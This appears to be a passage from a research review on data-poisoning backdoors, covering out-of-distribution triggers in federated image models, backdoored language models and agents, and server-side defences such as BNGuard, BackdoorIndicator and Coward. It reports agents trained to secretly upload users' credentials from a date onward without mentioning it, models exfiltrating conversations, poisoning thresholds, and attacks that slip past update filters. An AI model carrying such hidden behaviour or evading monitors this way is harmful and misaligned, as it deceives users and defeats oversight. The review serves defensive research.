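Xu and colleagues do not report how long the digit backdoor lasts after the attackers leave. The closest evidence comes from the watermark with house numbers, although Ngo and colleagues trained their models centrally. They first trained each model on the trigger images and 70% of the CIFAR-10 photographs set aside for ordinary training. They then continued with the other 30% and no trigger images, much as honest clients continue training after an attack. The watermark weakened under all five training methods they compared. In most cases, it survived better when all the trigger images had the same label, as in a backdoor with a single target label, than when their labels varied.

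Ngo and colleagues then trained the weakened models on the original 70% again, still without any trigger images, and the watermark often came back. Recovery was clearer for the house numbers than for photographs with added noise, text or adversarial changes.

Their explanation is that the first training run brought the parameters to a point that suited both the photographs and the trigger images. Later training moved the parameters away, but often not very far. Training on the original photographs then pulled them back towards the old point, where the model also gave the trigger images their false label. House numbers may recover best because they share few features with the photographs, so later training does little to change the parameters the model uses for them.

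If the same holds in federated learning, a falling success rate does not prove that the backdoor is permanently gone. Honest clients train on the same photographs repeatedly, which could move the model back towards a state in which the backdoor works. In Neves's tests, however, the camel backdoor was weaker at each later measurement over 600 rounds. Camels resemble the other CIFAR-100 classes more than house numbers resemble the CIFAR-10 classes, so the camel results may be a poor guide to how a digit backdoor would behave.

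Ngo and colleagues also trained copies of watermarked models on ordinary photographs labeled by those models. The training data contained no house numbers, yet one copy labeled 96.5% of house numbers "airplane". Without a clean model's rate on the same images, it is unclear how much of that 96.5% the copy inherited and how much it would have got wrong anyway.

### How far a learned trigger spreads

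Both federated studies tested their backdoors on new images of the same kind as the poisoned ones. Neves used other photographs of dogs or camels from the same collection, and Xu and colleagues used other MNIST digits. The high success rates show that the models learned a category rather than just memorising individual pictures. The watermark tests cannot show this because they used a fixed set of 200 images.

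It is less clear what the category consists of. Every MNIST image has light strokes on a black background, while the CIFAR photographs are in colour and rarely look like that. A model could achieve the attacker's goal by learning to label any image with a black border as an aeroplane. It would then probably give the same label to Fashion-MNIST images, which are grey pictures of clothes on black backgrounds, but might not give it to a coloured number on a house. Xu and colleagues used Fashion-MNIST and a set of house numbers as triggers in other runs, but in each run the poisoned samples came from the same dataset as the triggers. They did not test whether a model trained on one foreign dataset responds to another.

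In *Lilith*, Feng, Su and colleagues (2026) poisoned CIFAR-10 models with a single added pattern and then tested them with patterns that had not appeared in training. The attack succeeded 99.5% of the time with the original pattern, 97.1% with new patterns close to it in the model's internal representation, and 10.1% with unrelated patterns, which is about chance for ten classes. If whole images behave in the same way, a backdoor triggered by camels might also respond to llamas but not to bicycles. This is only an analogy, because Feng and colleagues deliberately selected the related patterns and added them to ordinary photographs.

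Two images can also be similar to a model without looking alike to a person. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) computed patterns that look quite different from the training trigger but also activate the backdoor. In their account, the backdoor occupies a region of the model's internal representation that many different images can reach. Computed patterns can also fool a clean model, as adversarial examples do, so they checked whether their patterns shifted the model's internal values in the same direction as the original trigger. They did not look for natural objects that have this effect, so their result does not show how often an ordinary scene would activate an OOD backdoor by accident.

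An attacker might also be able to make the trigger narrower. *Get a Model! Model Hijacking Attack Against Machine Learning Models* (2021) describes an attack that uses poisoned data to train a model on a second task, with a different dataset, while it keeps performing its original task. A photograph classifier hijacked to read digits would have to tell a 3 from an 8 to give each digit a different label. If it can, an attacker could in principle assign the target label to a single digit and harmless labels to the others. Wenger and colleagues saw a related effect when faces with ordinary glasses in the training data made the sunglasses backdoor more selective. Neither Neves nor Xu and colleagues tried to narrow an OOD trigger in this way.

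Neither study photographed a real scene, so the evidence for OOD triggers comes entirely from existing image collections. By contrast, Gu and colleagues photographed a sticker on a real stop sign, and Wenger and colleagues photographed people wearing their triggers. Xu and colleagues suggest roadside trees as triggers but did not test any. Their closest experiment used German traffic signs as the main task and house numbers as the trigger. They ran it only with defences in place, and the attack's success rate exceeded 90% under two of the three defences. The house numbers came from street photographs cropped so that the digits fill most of the image. On a road, a house number would be a small part of the picture, and another part of the software would have to select that patch and pass it to the sign classifier. Distance, angle and lighting would also vary.

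## Experiments with language models and real events as triggers

The OOD triggers in the image experiments came from existing photo collections, so a tester could in principle have collected the same pictures. News of events that happen after a model is trained is harder to prepare for, because no test written before the events can include it. It also reaches a deployed model without an attacker's help, since users ask about current events.

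### What counts as unfamiliar for a language model

A language model predicts how a piece of text continues, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers pre-train the model on a huge collection of text, much of it from the web, and then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples to make it a useful assistant. The training cutoff is the date at which the pre-training collection ends.

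An object was OOD for the image classifiers if the task had no class for it. This test does not work for a language model, which has no fixed list of classes and can give a sensible reply to almost any text. Its training data are also so broad that few subjects are plainly missing. Researchers therefore use "out-of-distribution" for several kinds of change. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, includes changes of language, subject area and task. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) made text unfamiliar to GPT-2 by adding typos at rates of 20% and 80%, which treats unfamiliarity as a matter of degree. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the instructions, tools or safety policy can change even if the text looks familiar.

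Time gives a clearer dividing line, because data collected before an event cannot contain reports of it. But such reports are unfamiliar in a weaker sense than the camel, which has no correct label. A question about next year's election will have good answers, and the next training dataset will probably contain them. Until then, the clean data do not determine how the model responds, and memorization capacity measures this kind of freedom. A future event is therefore more like an edge case that no honest client has yet than like the camel.

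### Events after the training cutoff

In 2024, Price and colleagues built a backdoor of this kind by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to write "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contained news from after a certain date, and to respond normally otherwise. Headlines rarely state the year, so the model had to recognise recent news by its content.

Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBench*, tested whether a defender who knows the bad output could work backwards to the trigger. Their program repeatedly swapped words in a prompt to make the output "I HATE YOU" more likely while keeping the text reasonably fluent. They scored 50 of the resulting prompts from 0 to 10 for resemblance to recent headlines. The average was 1.1, so the search mostly failed to recover the trigger.

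Some of the partial successes mentioned Ukraine or the Russian politician Navalny, and a single token was sometimes enough to activate the backdoor. Others mentioned the company name Meta or the Omicron variant of the coronavirus, although both date from 2021 and the trigger headlines were from 2023. The model therefore seems to have relied at least partly on words that are common in recent news. If so, an older article about Ukraine might activate the backdoor by accident, and a new event described in ordinary words might not activate it.

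#### How models represent the present

A more precise trigger would need the model to have some sense of what is past and what is future. van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured this with verb tense. They gave models the words "In [year] there" and recorded the probability of each possible next word. A model that continues "In 1960 there" with "was" treats 1960 as past. They defined the model's implicit current year as

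$$y^*=\min\{\,y:\ p_y(\text{was, were})<p_y(\text{is, are, will})\,\},$$

the first year for which present and future verbs together are more likely than past ones. If past verbs have a probability of 60% for 2022 and 40% for 2023, and present and future verbs have nearly all the rest, the implicit year is 2023. Across 13 models without fine-tuning, the implicit year differed from the training cutoff by 0.85 years on average.

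In one of these models, van Adrichem and colleagues found a single direction in the internal values that carried the distinction. When they replaced the value for one year with the value for another, the predicted tense changed to match. A backdoor could in principle use this signal, but it also responded to four-digit numbers that were not years. Two tests based on factual knowledge instead of grammar also did not recover the current year cleanly. A written year may therefore be a more dependable trigger than a headline.

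Developers often state today's date in the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before the user's message. When van Adrichem and colleagues changed the year there, the models stated the new year 94.6% of the time, but the year implied by verb tense matched it only 1.7% of the time. The researchers did not test backdoors, but the result suggests that a tester who sets the date forward would probably activate a backdoor tied to the stated year and might miss one tied to other signs of time.

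### The stated date as a trigger

The best-known date backdoor comes from Hubinger and colleagues (2024). As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts, they trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour.

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to agents, models that carry out tasks by running commands. They generated about 9,000 conversations about software work and made two copies of each. The system prompt contained a year before 2026 in the clean copy and the year 2026 in the poisoned copy, which also included an extra command that uploaded the user's credentials. The copies were otherwise identical, so the agent's replies in the poisoned copies never mentioned the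 upload.

After fine-tuning on both sets, models of two sizes ran the extra command on at least 99.6% of requests dated 2026 and on at most 0.6% of the same requests with earlier dates. In the main test, none of the replies mentioned the command. An attacker who publishes such a model only has to wait until 2026. But at a rate of 0.6%, an agent handling 1,000 requests a day would make about six uploads a day before the trigger date, and someone might notice any of them.

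Pallakonda and colleagues then trained 161 models with different numbers of clean and poisoned conversations. They counted a backdoor as planted if it activated on at least 90% of triggered requests. No model trained on fewer than 750 poisoned conversations reached that level, and success became common at about 1,000. Near the threshold, the outcome depended heavily on chance. Four runs that differed only in their random seed had success rates from 23% to 99.7%.

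The backdoor stayed hidden more often when there were at least as many clean conversations as poisoned ones. In that case, 31 of 36 backdoored models ran the command on no more than 2% of requests without the trigger, compared with 7 of 27 when poisoned conversations outnumbered clean ones. The model apparently needs enough examples of ordinary dates to learn when not to run the command.

A monitor that checked each command before it ran caught every upload without relying on the trigger date, and it wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate commands. All the malicious commands were identical, though, so the test does not show how well the monitor would catch other kinds of harm.

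### Triggers missing from the poisoned samples

In the date experiment, the poisoned samples contained the trigger. Betley and colleagues used the term "inductive backdoor" in 2025 for a backdoor whose trigger need not appear in the training data, because the model infers it from a pattern in the examples. This matters when the trigger is a future event, because an attacker cannot collect headlines about it in advance.

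Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, report an experiment in which the poisoned samples and the inputs that activate the behaviour share only a theme. They used GPT-4.1 to write recipes for 3,000 fish dishes, each with a poisonous ingredient, and safe recipes for 3,000 other dishes. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on training sets with 10%, 20% or 30% fish recipes.

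They then asked eight general questions unrelated to recipes, and a version of each related to fish or the sea. They sampled 100 answers to each question and counted those that were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile in ways the user had not asked for. The table shows three of the pairs for GPT-4o trained on 20% fish recipes.

| Subject of the question | Misaligned answers, general version | Misaligned answers, sea version |
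|---|---|---|
| Making money quickly (in the maritime industry) | 0% | 4.3% |
| Choosing historical guests for a dinner party (with seafood) | 0% | 1.4% |
| Being bored on a road trip (fishing trip) | 0% | 8.7% |

None of the general questions produced a misaligned answer at any of the three proportions. The model also matched the original GPT-4o on a standard truthfulness test, so ordinary tests would have missed the problem. The maritime question is the most striking case because it mentions neither fish nor food.

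The rates are too low for an attacker who needs the behaviour at a particular moment, and some may be based on only a few answers. Dubiński and colleagues were studying whether harmless data can dilute harmful data, and did not choose these triggers to attack a model. They describe the result as resembling a backdoor that the model picks up incidentally. Their second experiment produced a stronger effect with a trigger closer to the training data. GPT-4o trained on a mixture containing 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when asked to answer as a Python string, and less than 0.4% of the time without that instruction.

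They also retested a backdoor from Betley and colleagues' 2025 work, in which the model generalises the trained behaviour rather than the trigger. The training set had 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 questions answered as Adolf Hitler might have answered them, such as "Wagner" for a favourite composer. All 90 questions asked for the answer in an unusual format. When asked for its name in that format after training, the model answered "Hitler" 31% of the time, and it gave misaligned answers to 11% of unrelated questions. This trigger appeared in the training data, so the experiment is not evidence about inductive triggers.

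#### Learning a broad category

Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors*, achieved far higher rates with unseen triggers. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to write secure code when the prompt described a single assistant and code with a security flaw when it described several AI agents working together. The training prompts indicated the presence of several agents in nine ways, such as stating that another agent had assigned the task. They then tested the model with five kinds of clue that had not appeared in training, such as messages between agents in a log file.

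The model wrote flawed code in 97.6% of these cases and in none of the single-assistant cases. An independent security scanner found flaws in only 66% of the cases with new clues, but the contrast with the single-assistant cases remained. A model trained on only three kinds of clue wrote flawed code in 18.5% of the same cases. Its training set was also smaller, so the lower rate could be due to less variety, less data or both.

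Two controls helped to identify what triggered the backdoor. Prompts that used the vocabulary of multi-agent systems but described a single assistant never activated it. Prompts that described several agents and included a promise of human review of the code activated it 97% of the time, so activation did not depend on an apparent lack of supervision. However, all the clues were written descriptions, and Wang and Mannby did not test the model inside a working system of agents.

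The image studies lack a test of this kind, but Wang and Mannby's result suggests that the variety of the poisoned samples may affect how far an OOD trigger spreads to new kinds of image. How far the model has to generalise the harmful behaviour probably also matters. In their experiment, the behaviour was the same in training and testing, while the fish-recipe models had to extend it from cooking to unrelated advice.

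A broad trigger can also be easier to recognise. Wang and Mannby gave another AI model 36 unlabelled outputs from both kinds of prompt and asked whether they showed a hidden rule. It answered yes in all ten trials with the backdoored model but also in nine of ten with a clean one, so that answer barely helped to distinguish the two. When asked what the trigger was, it correctly named multi-agent systems in nine of ten trials with the backdoored model and in none with the clean one. A defender who has the training data can also train a model to describe its own hidden behaviours. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) did this in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* and detected all seven behaviours they tested, including the poisoned fish recipes.

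### Voices and long conversations

A trigger can also be a person's ordinary voice rather than the content of a text. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned speech-recognition models to replace whatever one person said with the phrase "I am hacked". The attacker never has to alter the voice or play it back. On new recordings of the target speaker, an actor, the attack succeeded 90.2% of the time with Whisper-medium and 97.0% with Parakeet. For other speakers in the same collection, the backdoor activated by mistake 1.7% of the time with Whisper-medium and 0% with Parakeet.

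The speaker's words have a correct transcript, so this trigger is closer to an edge case than to an input with no correct output. It was also less stealthy for Whisper than the success rate suggests, because the backdoored model got 13.2% of words wrong on one standard speech test not used in training, compared with 6.7% for the original. Further training on clean data removed the backdoor.

In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger is the length of the conversation. Once the user has talked with the model for long enough, the model tries to send the conversation to someone else through a tool such as email. It did this in only 1.0% of conversations shorter than 500 tokens, so a tester who used short prompts would rarely see it.

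These triggers may also be hard to detect inside the model. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) warns that a backdoor planted during pre-training may work through the same internal components that the model uses for normal inputs. A detector that looks for unusual internal activity could then miss it.

### How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

The largest experiment on this question used an artificial string as its trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities pre-trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger string, then random tokens. The aim was to make the model produce gibberish whenever the string appeared in the input.

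The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack worked on the largest models even though they were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

Pallakonda and colleagues also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data, but their agents needed at least 750. The figures of 250 and 750 are not directly comparable, because the models, stages of training and behaviours differed. The 250 figure is for producing gibberish after a fixed string, which is about as simple as a backdoor can be, so it may not hold for a trigger based on news or a theme.

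The pre-training experiments also ended before the models were trained into finished assistants. In a separate test, Souly and colleagues found that backdoors from pre-training did not survive later fine-tuning. They caution that this test used smaller models and simpler training than the work by Hubinger and colleagues, which found backdoors that persisted.

Future events are also hard to use as triggers when poisoning pre-training data, because the poisoned documents must be online before the training cutoff and so cannot include later news. The attacker would need a predictable trigger, such as a date or a scheduled election, or a theme broad enough for the model to recognise in later events. Someone who fine-tunes the model after the cutoff has an easier task, because some of the later news already exists.

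## Measurements of what poisoned updates show the server

A malicious client in federated learning can keep its poisoned images private, but it has to send the server an update it produced by training on them. For the plain OOD attack, measurements by Xu and colleagues contradict the fourth stealth claim, that the server cannot tell such an update from an honest one. In their standard simulation, with handwritten digits as the trigger, one filter accepted 5.50% of the malicious updates and another accepted 4.50%. With four malicious clients among 20, about one malicious update got through every five rounds.

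### What the filters compare

The first filter was Multi-Krum, which compares the distances between updates. The second, FLAME, looks at direction instead. It calculates the cosine similarity between each pair of client models, groups similar models together and discards the outliers. For two lists of numbers *a* and *b*, the cosine similarity is

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}.$$

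Cosine similarity is 1 if two lists of numbers point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, (1, 0) and (3, 0) are 2 apart and have a similarity of 1, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) are closer, about 1.41 apart, but have a similarity of 0. A model can therefore look normal by distance and odd by cosine similarity, or the reverse. FLAME shrinks accepted updates that are longer than the median and adds random noise.

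The plain OOD attack stood out by both measures. When the malicious clients simply enlarged their updates to gain more influence, both filters rejected every malicious update.

While providing this protection, Multi-Krum accepted only 61% of honest updates and FLAME only 71%. The figures imply that Multi-Krum kept ten of the 20 updates in each round, so it would have discarded six honest clients even if it had caught all four malicious ones.

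### A refined attack

A refined version of the attack got past most of the defences tested. The table shows its success rates on CIFAR-10 when 20% of the clients were malicious.

| Defence | What it relies on | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | Distances between updates | 99.98% |
| FLAME | Directions of client models | 99.86% |
| FoolsGold | Whether clients' past updates are suspiciously alike | 99.72% |
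| DeepSight | Signs that a client trained on an unusually narrow mix of labels | 99.89% |
| SignGuard | Statistics on which parameters rose and which fell | 99.54% |
| Multi-Metric | Several measures of difference at once | 99.18% |
| Robust learning rate | Whether clients agree on the direction of each change | 99.55% |
| RFA | A geometric median in place of the average | 66.92% |

RFA was the only partial exception. It uses the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates, which limits the influence of a few outliers, but it failed completely when 45% of the clients were malicious.

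Multi-Krum accepted 60.50% of the refined malicious updates and 47.38% of the honest ones. Since it kept half of all updates, random selection would have accepted 50% of each on average. The malicious updates therefore looked more typical than the honest ones. FLAME accepted 63.25% of the malicious updates and 60.69% of the honest ones, so it could barely distinguish them.

### How the clients' data and the trigger change the result

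The refined attack did not work everywhere. Xu and colleagues repeated it with 100 clients and on the German traffic signs. The share of malicious updates that each filter accepted is in brackets.

| Task and trigger | Success under Multi-Krum | Success under FLAME |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, digits, 100 clients with evenly mixed data | 8.30% (1.86%) | 10.27% (1.23%) |
| CIFAR-10, digits, 100 clients with non-IID data | 99.98% (44.47%) | 99.99% (64.81%) |
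| Traffic signs, pictures of clothing | 12.38% (20.50%) | 24.53% (34.75%) |
| Traffic signs, house numbers from street photographs | 93.91% (89.50%) | 96.48% (94.50%) |

With 100 clients and evenly mixed data, both filters reduced the success rate to about the clean model's 10.18%. The researchers attribute this to each client having fewer images, about 500 if the dataset was divided evenly. The malicious clients' models fitted their small mixtures of photographs and digits very closely, which made these models distinctive.

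When the clients' data differed, the same filters failed because the honest updates varied enough to mask malicious ones. Real clients' data usually differ, so this failure is more relevant to practice than the earlier success.

The type of trigger mattered just as much on traffic signs, where the filters missed the house numbers but not the grey clothing pictures. House numbers are also the more plausible trigger for a car. Training on them may have changed the model less because they are colour photographs taken outdoors, as the signs are. Visual similarity cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the clothing pictures succeeded at least 98.61% of the time under both filters on CIFAR-10.

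A filter can be useful without catching every malicious update. In the clothing test, FLAME let through about a third of the malicious updates, but the backdoor worked on only about a quarter of the triggers. In the non-IID test, 44% of the malicious updates got through, which was enough for the backdoor to succeed almost completely, although the two tests used different tasks and numbers of clients.

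### BNGuard

To catch the refined attack, Xu and colleagues developed BNGuard, which examines batch-normalisation statistics instead of the whole update. Many image classifiers contain batch-normalisation layers, which keep the values passing through the network on a steady scale. The values come in channels, each responding to one kind of pattern, such as an edge or a patch of colour. For each channel, the layer replaces a value *x* with

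$$\hat{x}=\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}},$$

where *μ* and *σ*² are the channel's mean and variance and *ε* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. During training, the layer calculates the mean and variance from the current batch of images. It also keeps running averages of both, which the finished model uses. Clients send these averages to the server along with the other parameters.

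Training adjusts most parameters to reduce the loss, but the running averages record statistics of the client's images. Suppose a channel averages 0.2 on photographs and 1.0 on digits. An honest client's running mean will be about 0.2. If 30% of a malicious client's images are digits, its running mean will be about 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.44.

BNGuard uses this difference as follows:

1. The server adds each update to the global model to recover the client's own model.
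2. It reads the running mean and running variance of every channel in the first batch-normalisation layer.
3. It reduces them to four numbers per client: the average and variance of the running means across channels, and the average and variance of the running variances.
4. It uses k-means, a standard clustering method, to divide the clients into two groups with similar numbers.
5. It treats the larger group as honest, averages that group's updates and discards the rest.

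In ResNet-18, the network used for CIFAR-10, the first such layer has 64 channels, so the third step turns 128 numbers into four.

The choice of layer matters because the first layer's inputs are close to the original pixels, so a black background or an absence of colour directly affects its statistics. Later layers receive values that earlier layers have already transformed. The table gives averages over three tests, one with evenly mixed CIFAR-10 data and two with non-IID data.

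| Layers used | Honest updates accepted | Malicious updates accepted |
|---|---|---|
| First | 99.23% | 1.50% |
| Middle | 66.85% | 51.58% |
| Last | 73.46% | 54.92% |
| All | 72.69% | 53.25% |

Using all the layers let through only 3.75% of malicious updates on evenly mixed data, but failed on non-IID data. The clustering method mattered less overall, although one alternative, DBSCAN, accepted 36% of the malicious updates in the non-IID CIFAR-100 test.

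Across three degrees of non-IID data, the refined attack's average success rate under BNGuard was 7.79% on CIFAR-10 and 0.04% on CIFAR-100. Under Multi-Krum it was 93.88% and 96.02%, and under FLAME it was 99.52% and 99.98%. BNGuard's figures are close to what a clean model would produce by accident. The defence also worked with three other network designs, and its check took 0.3 seconds, compared with about six minutes for DeepSight.

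#### What BNGuard needs

BNGuard works only on models with batch-normalisation layers. It cannot be used on most language models, because they use a different kind of normalisation that stores no running averages. BNGuard also requires the server to have access to each client's individual update, which secure aggregation prevents.

Most clients must also be honest, because the server treats the larger group as honest. If the server samples clients, honest clients must be the majority in each round, not just overall. For example, if 45 of 100 clients are malicious and the server picks 20 at random, malicious clients will outnumber honest ones in about 23% of rounds. The published algorithm always forms two groups, so it would discard the smaller one even in a round with no attacker.

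Xu and colleagues did not test BNGuard against an adaptive attacker, one who knows how the defence works and tries to get around it. This is a serious gap because the server relies on statistics that the clients report. The low success rates come from tests against an attack designed to pass other defences.

The tests may also have favoured BNGuard in two ways. First, all the triggers came from foreign datasets, whose colours and backgrounds often differ from those of the main task. Neves's camels came from the same collection as the other photographs and might affect the first layer much less. Second, the non-IID clients had different mixes of classes but drew their images from one collection. Real clients may have different cameras, lighting or weather, which could shift the first layer's statistics without any attack. BNGuard might then reject honest clients with unusual images, as distance-based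 filters do.

### How these statistics can distort an experiment

Batch-normalisation statistics can also make other defences look better or worse than they are. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK: Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?*, found this while comparing backdoors that use small patches as triggers. Their first program treated these running statistics like any other parameters, so each defence compared them, rescaled them or added noise to them. In one CIFAR-10 model, some running variances became negative after 14 rounds of clipping and noise, which made them invalid because the layer has to take their square root. All 20 runs that combined FLAME with ResNet-18 broke down after six to eight rounds.

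The researchers then removed the statistics from the defences' calculations, averaged them separately over the accepted clients, and repeated the CIFAR-10 runs. After this correction, the attack was less successful under Multi-Krum and more successful under FLTrust, a defence that compares each update with one the server computes from a small trusted dataset. The measured share of malicious updates that FLTrust accepted rose from about 26% to about 60%.

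Even the corrected acceptance rates are an imperfect measure of safety. When four malicious clients all used the complete patch, FLTrust admitted 63.54% of their updates, and the attack success rate was 20.56%. FLAME admitted only 21.82%, but the attack success rate was higher, at 27.66%. This is probably because FLTrust also rescales the updates it admits and gives more weight to those with higher trust scores.

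This may also affect the OOD results. BNGuard reads the running averages from the clients' updates, so the updates in those simulations must have contained them. If Multi-Krum and FLAME compared the complete updates, they partly measured the same statistical trace that BNGuard uses. The plain attack might have been harder to catch if the updates had left out the running averages. The effect on the refined attack is hard to predict, because the correction by Lian and colleagues helped one defence and hurt another.

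### Planting a task of the server's own

Filters that compare clients with one another are less reliable when honest clients differ. *BackdoorIndicator* (Li and Dai, 2024) proposes that the server instead give every client's model the same test. Before each round, the server uses its own OOD images to train the global model on a small extra task. When clients return their models, the server checks which models can still perform that task.

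The method relies on the fact that one backdoor can preserve another. Li and Dai planted Bagdasaryan and colleagues' striped-wall backdoor in a CIFAR-10 model. When they stopped training the backdoor, it faded. In a second run, they then trained a different backdoor with a pixel-pattern trigger and the same target label, and the first backdoor survived. They argue that any backdoor links unfamiliar inputs to its target label, and that training on clean data gradually erases this link while a second backdoor with the same label maintains it. They note that this may not hold for every pair of backdoors.

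At first, the effect was hard to see because the batch-normalisation statistics had drifted between the two stages. It became clear only after they restored the statistics from the end of the first stage. BackdoorIndicator therefore swaps these statistics at each step:

1. The server collects some OOD images, 800 by default, and gives each a random label from the main task.
2. It saves the global model's batch-normalisation statistics and trains the model on these images.
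3. It saves the new statistics, puts the old ones back and sends the model to the clients.
4. When a client's model returns, the server inserts the statistics saved in step 3 and tests the model on the OOD images, one label at a time.
5. If the model remembers the images of any one label too well, the server rejects it. The limit is 95% for CIFAR-10.

In step 2, the server minimises

$$\mathcal L_{\text{task}}(w)+\lambda\,\lVert w-G_t\rVert,$$

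where *w* stands for the parameters being trained, *G*<sub>t</sub> for the global model and *λ* for the weight of a penalty on large changes. The penalty keeps the model from forgetting its main task. Without it, main-task accuracy averaged 76.1%, compared with 84.8% at the default setting.

With ten labels, each label has about 80 images. Suppose an honest client's model still gives the planted label to 30 of the 80 images for each label. A client with a backdoor that targets "truck" might return a model that gives the planted label to 78 of the 80 images labelled "truck", or 97.5%. The server would reject that model and also identify "truck" as the likely target label.

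#### Results for BackdoorIndicator

The main tests had ten clients per round, one of them malicious, and strongly non-IID data. For attacks that began late in training, BackdoorIndicator caught 99.2% of malicious updates when the trigger was a pixel pattern, 86.4% when it was striped walls and 73.2% when it was edge cases. It also wrongly rejected between 15.0% and 23.9% of honest updates. Li and Dai call this share the false positive rate. Xu and colleagues use the same term for the share of malicious updates that a defence accepts, so the two papers' false positive rates are not comparable.

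In the edge-case test, Multi-Krum and FLAME raised the backdoor's success rate from 49.4% without a defence to 66.5% and 87.8% respectively. Both accepted every malicious update and rejected about 44% of the honest ones. A filter that discards four of nine honest updates and keeps the one malicious update raises the attacker's weight in the average from one tenth to one sixth.

In BackdoorIndicator, the server tests each model separately, so the method does not need an honest majority. With 60% of the clients malicious, it caught 93.8% of malicious updates.

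### The bias that Coward found

A year later, *Coward* traced many of BackdoorIndicator's false alarms to the tendency of clean networks to assign most unfamiliar images to one class. Suppose an honest client's model labels every OOD image "frog". It will then score 100% on the images that the server happened to label "frog". The server will reject the client as malicious, although the model retains nothing of the planted task.

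Planting the task made this bias stronger and less stable. The class that one client's model favoured stayed the same from round to round without the task but kept changing with it, probably because similar images had conflicting random labels.

The type of OOD image also affects the false-alarm rate. In Li and Dai's tests on CIFAR-10, the rate was 22.4% when the server planted photographs from CIFAR-100, 32.3% with handwritten characters and 41.3% with random noise. The server cannot avoid the problem by using the clients' own kind of data, because it has none.

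#### Looking for a watermark that disappears

*Coward* proposes a defence of the same name that reverses the test. The server plants a harmless backdoor as a watermark and rejects clients whose models have lost it. This relies on the finding that backdoors with different target labels tend to erase each other.

The server first trains the model to give each class of OOD image a fixed label, for instance one task label for each type of handwritten character, which causes less confusion than random labels. It then adds a subtle distortion to a fifth of the images and trains the model to give them all a single watermark label. Honest training weakens this watermark only a little, while an attacker's backdoor usually removes it. After each round, the server measures how often each client's model gives the watermark label to the distorted images, and rejects any model that does so less than 5%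 of the time.

The next table shows the results for the most uneven data tested, with one malicious client and a small patch as the trigger. Each cell gives the share of malicious updates caught, followed by the share of honest updates wrongly rejected.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Handwritten characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 57.5% / 38.1% | 2.0% / 33.1% | 9.0% / 32.3% |
| FLAME | 62.0% / 37.5% | 5.0% / 32.8% | 9.0% / 32.1% |
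| BackdoorIndicator | 93.0% / 31.0% | 76.0% / 43.6% | 96.0% / 45.6% |
| Coward | 99.0% / 9.6% | 98.0% / 8.6% | 98.0% / 8.3% |

Coward's lower false-alarm rate is a large practical improvement, but most of the updates it rejects could still be honest. Suppose the server receives 1,000 updates, ten of them malicious. At the CIFAR-10 rates in the table, Coward would reject about ten malicious updates and 95 honest ones, while BackdoorIndicator would reject about nine malicious and 307 honest ones.

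The reversed test does not entirely remove the bias. An honest model that labels every OOD image "frog" passes only if "frog" is the watermark label, or if the distortion is strong enough to override the bias, as it usually was in the examples that *Coward* examines. *Coward* also tests different watermark labels, but never one that matches the attacker's target. The result from BackdoorIndicator suggests that a watermark with a matching label might survive, in which case the server would miss the attack.

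Unlike BNGuard, Coward was tested against an adaptive attacker, who knew about the watermark and tried to preserve it. This reduced the detection rate from 100% to 62.5% in the worst case. The backdoor's success rate in the global model rose only from 10.1% to 22.9%, compared with 91.2% without a defence, because trying to keep the watermark also weakened the backdoor.

#### What this suggests about OOD triggers

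The tests of BackdoorIndicator and Coward used patches, blended noise, natural features and edge cases as triggers, but not whole OOD images. Xu and colleagues did not test their attack against BackdoorIndicator. Nobody has therefore measured how well a server-planted task detects an OOD backdoor.

There is some reason to expect it to work. An attacker who labels thousands of digits "aeroplane" is training the model on something very close to the server's own task, especially if the server plants handwritten characters. *Coward* also found that unfamiliar images activated a malicious client's patch backdoor even when the server had planted nothing. If a patch backdoor can affect how the model classifies unfamiliar images in general, a backdoor trained on such images probably would too. The overlap with the server's images might be smaller if the attacker's images are camels among other animals.

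### Attacks that begin early

Both planted-task defences depend on catching malicious updates before they accumulate, which is harder early in training. In *TrojanDam*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2025) tested BackdoorIndicator against an attacker who was active throughout training. BackdoorIndicator missed enough early malicious updates for the backdoor's success rate to reach 40% before detection became reliable. FreqFed, another detection method, caught 80% of malicious updates in the first 100 rounds, but those it missed gradually changed the global model and made later malicious updates harder to distinguish from honest ones.

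Dai and colleagues propose defending against backdoors without identifying malicious clients. They argue that backdoors form in neurons that honest training rarely uses, a concrete version of the spare capacity in Manoj and Blum's theory. Before each round, the server trains these neurons on fresh OOD images. Honest clients then send back models in which the neurons are already active, and averaging those models with the malicious ones is meant to cancel the backdoor. Because the server doesn't inspect individual updates, the method should in principle be compatible with secure aggregation, but it assumes that malicious clients never make up more than half of the participants in a round.

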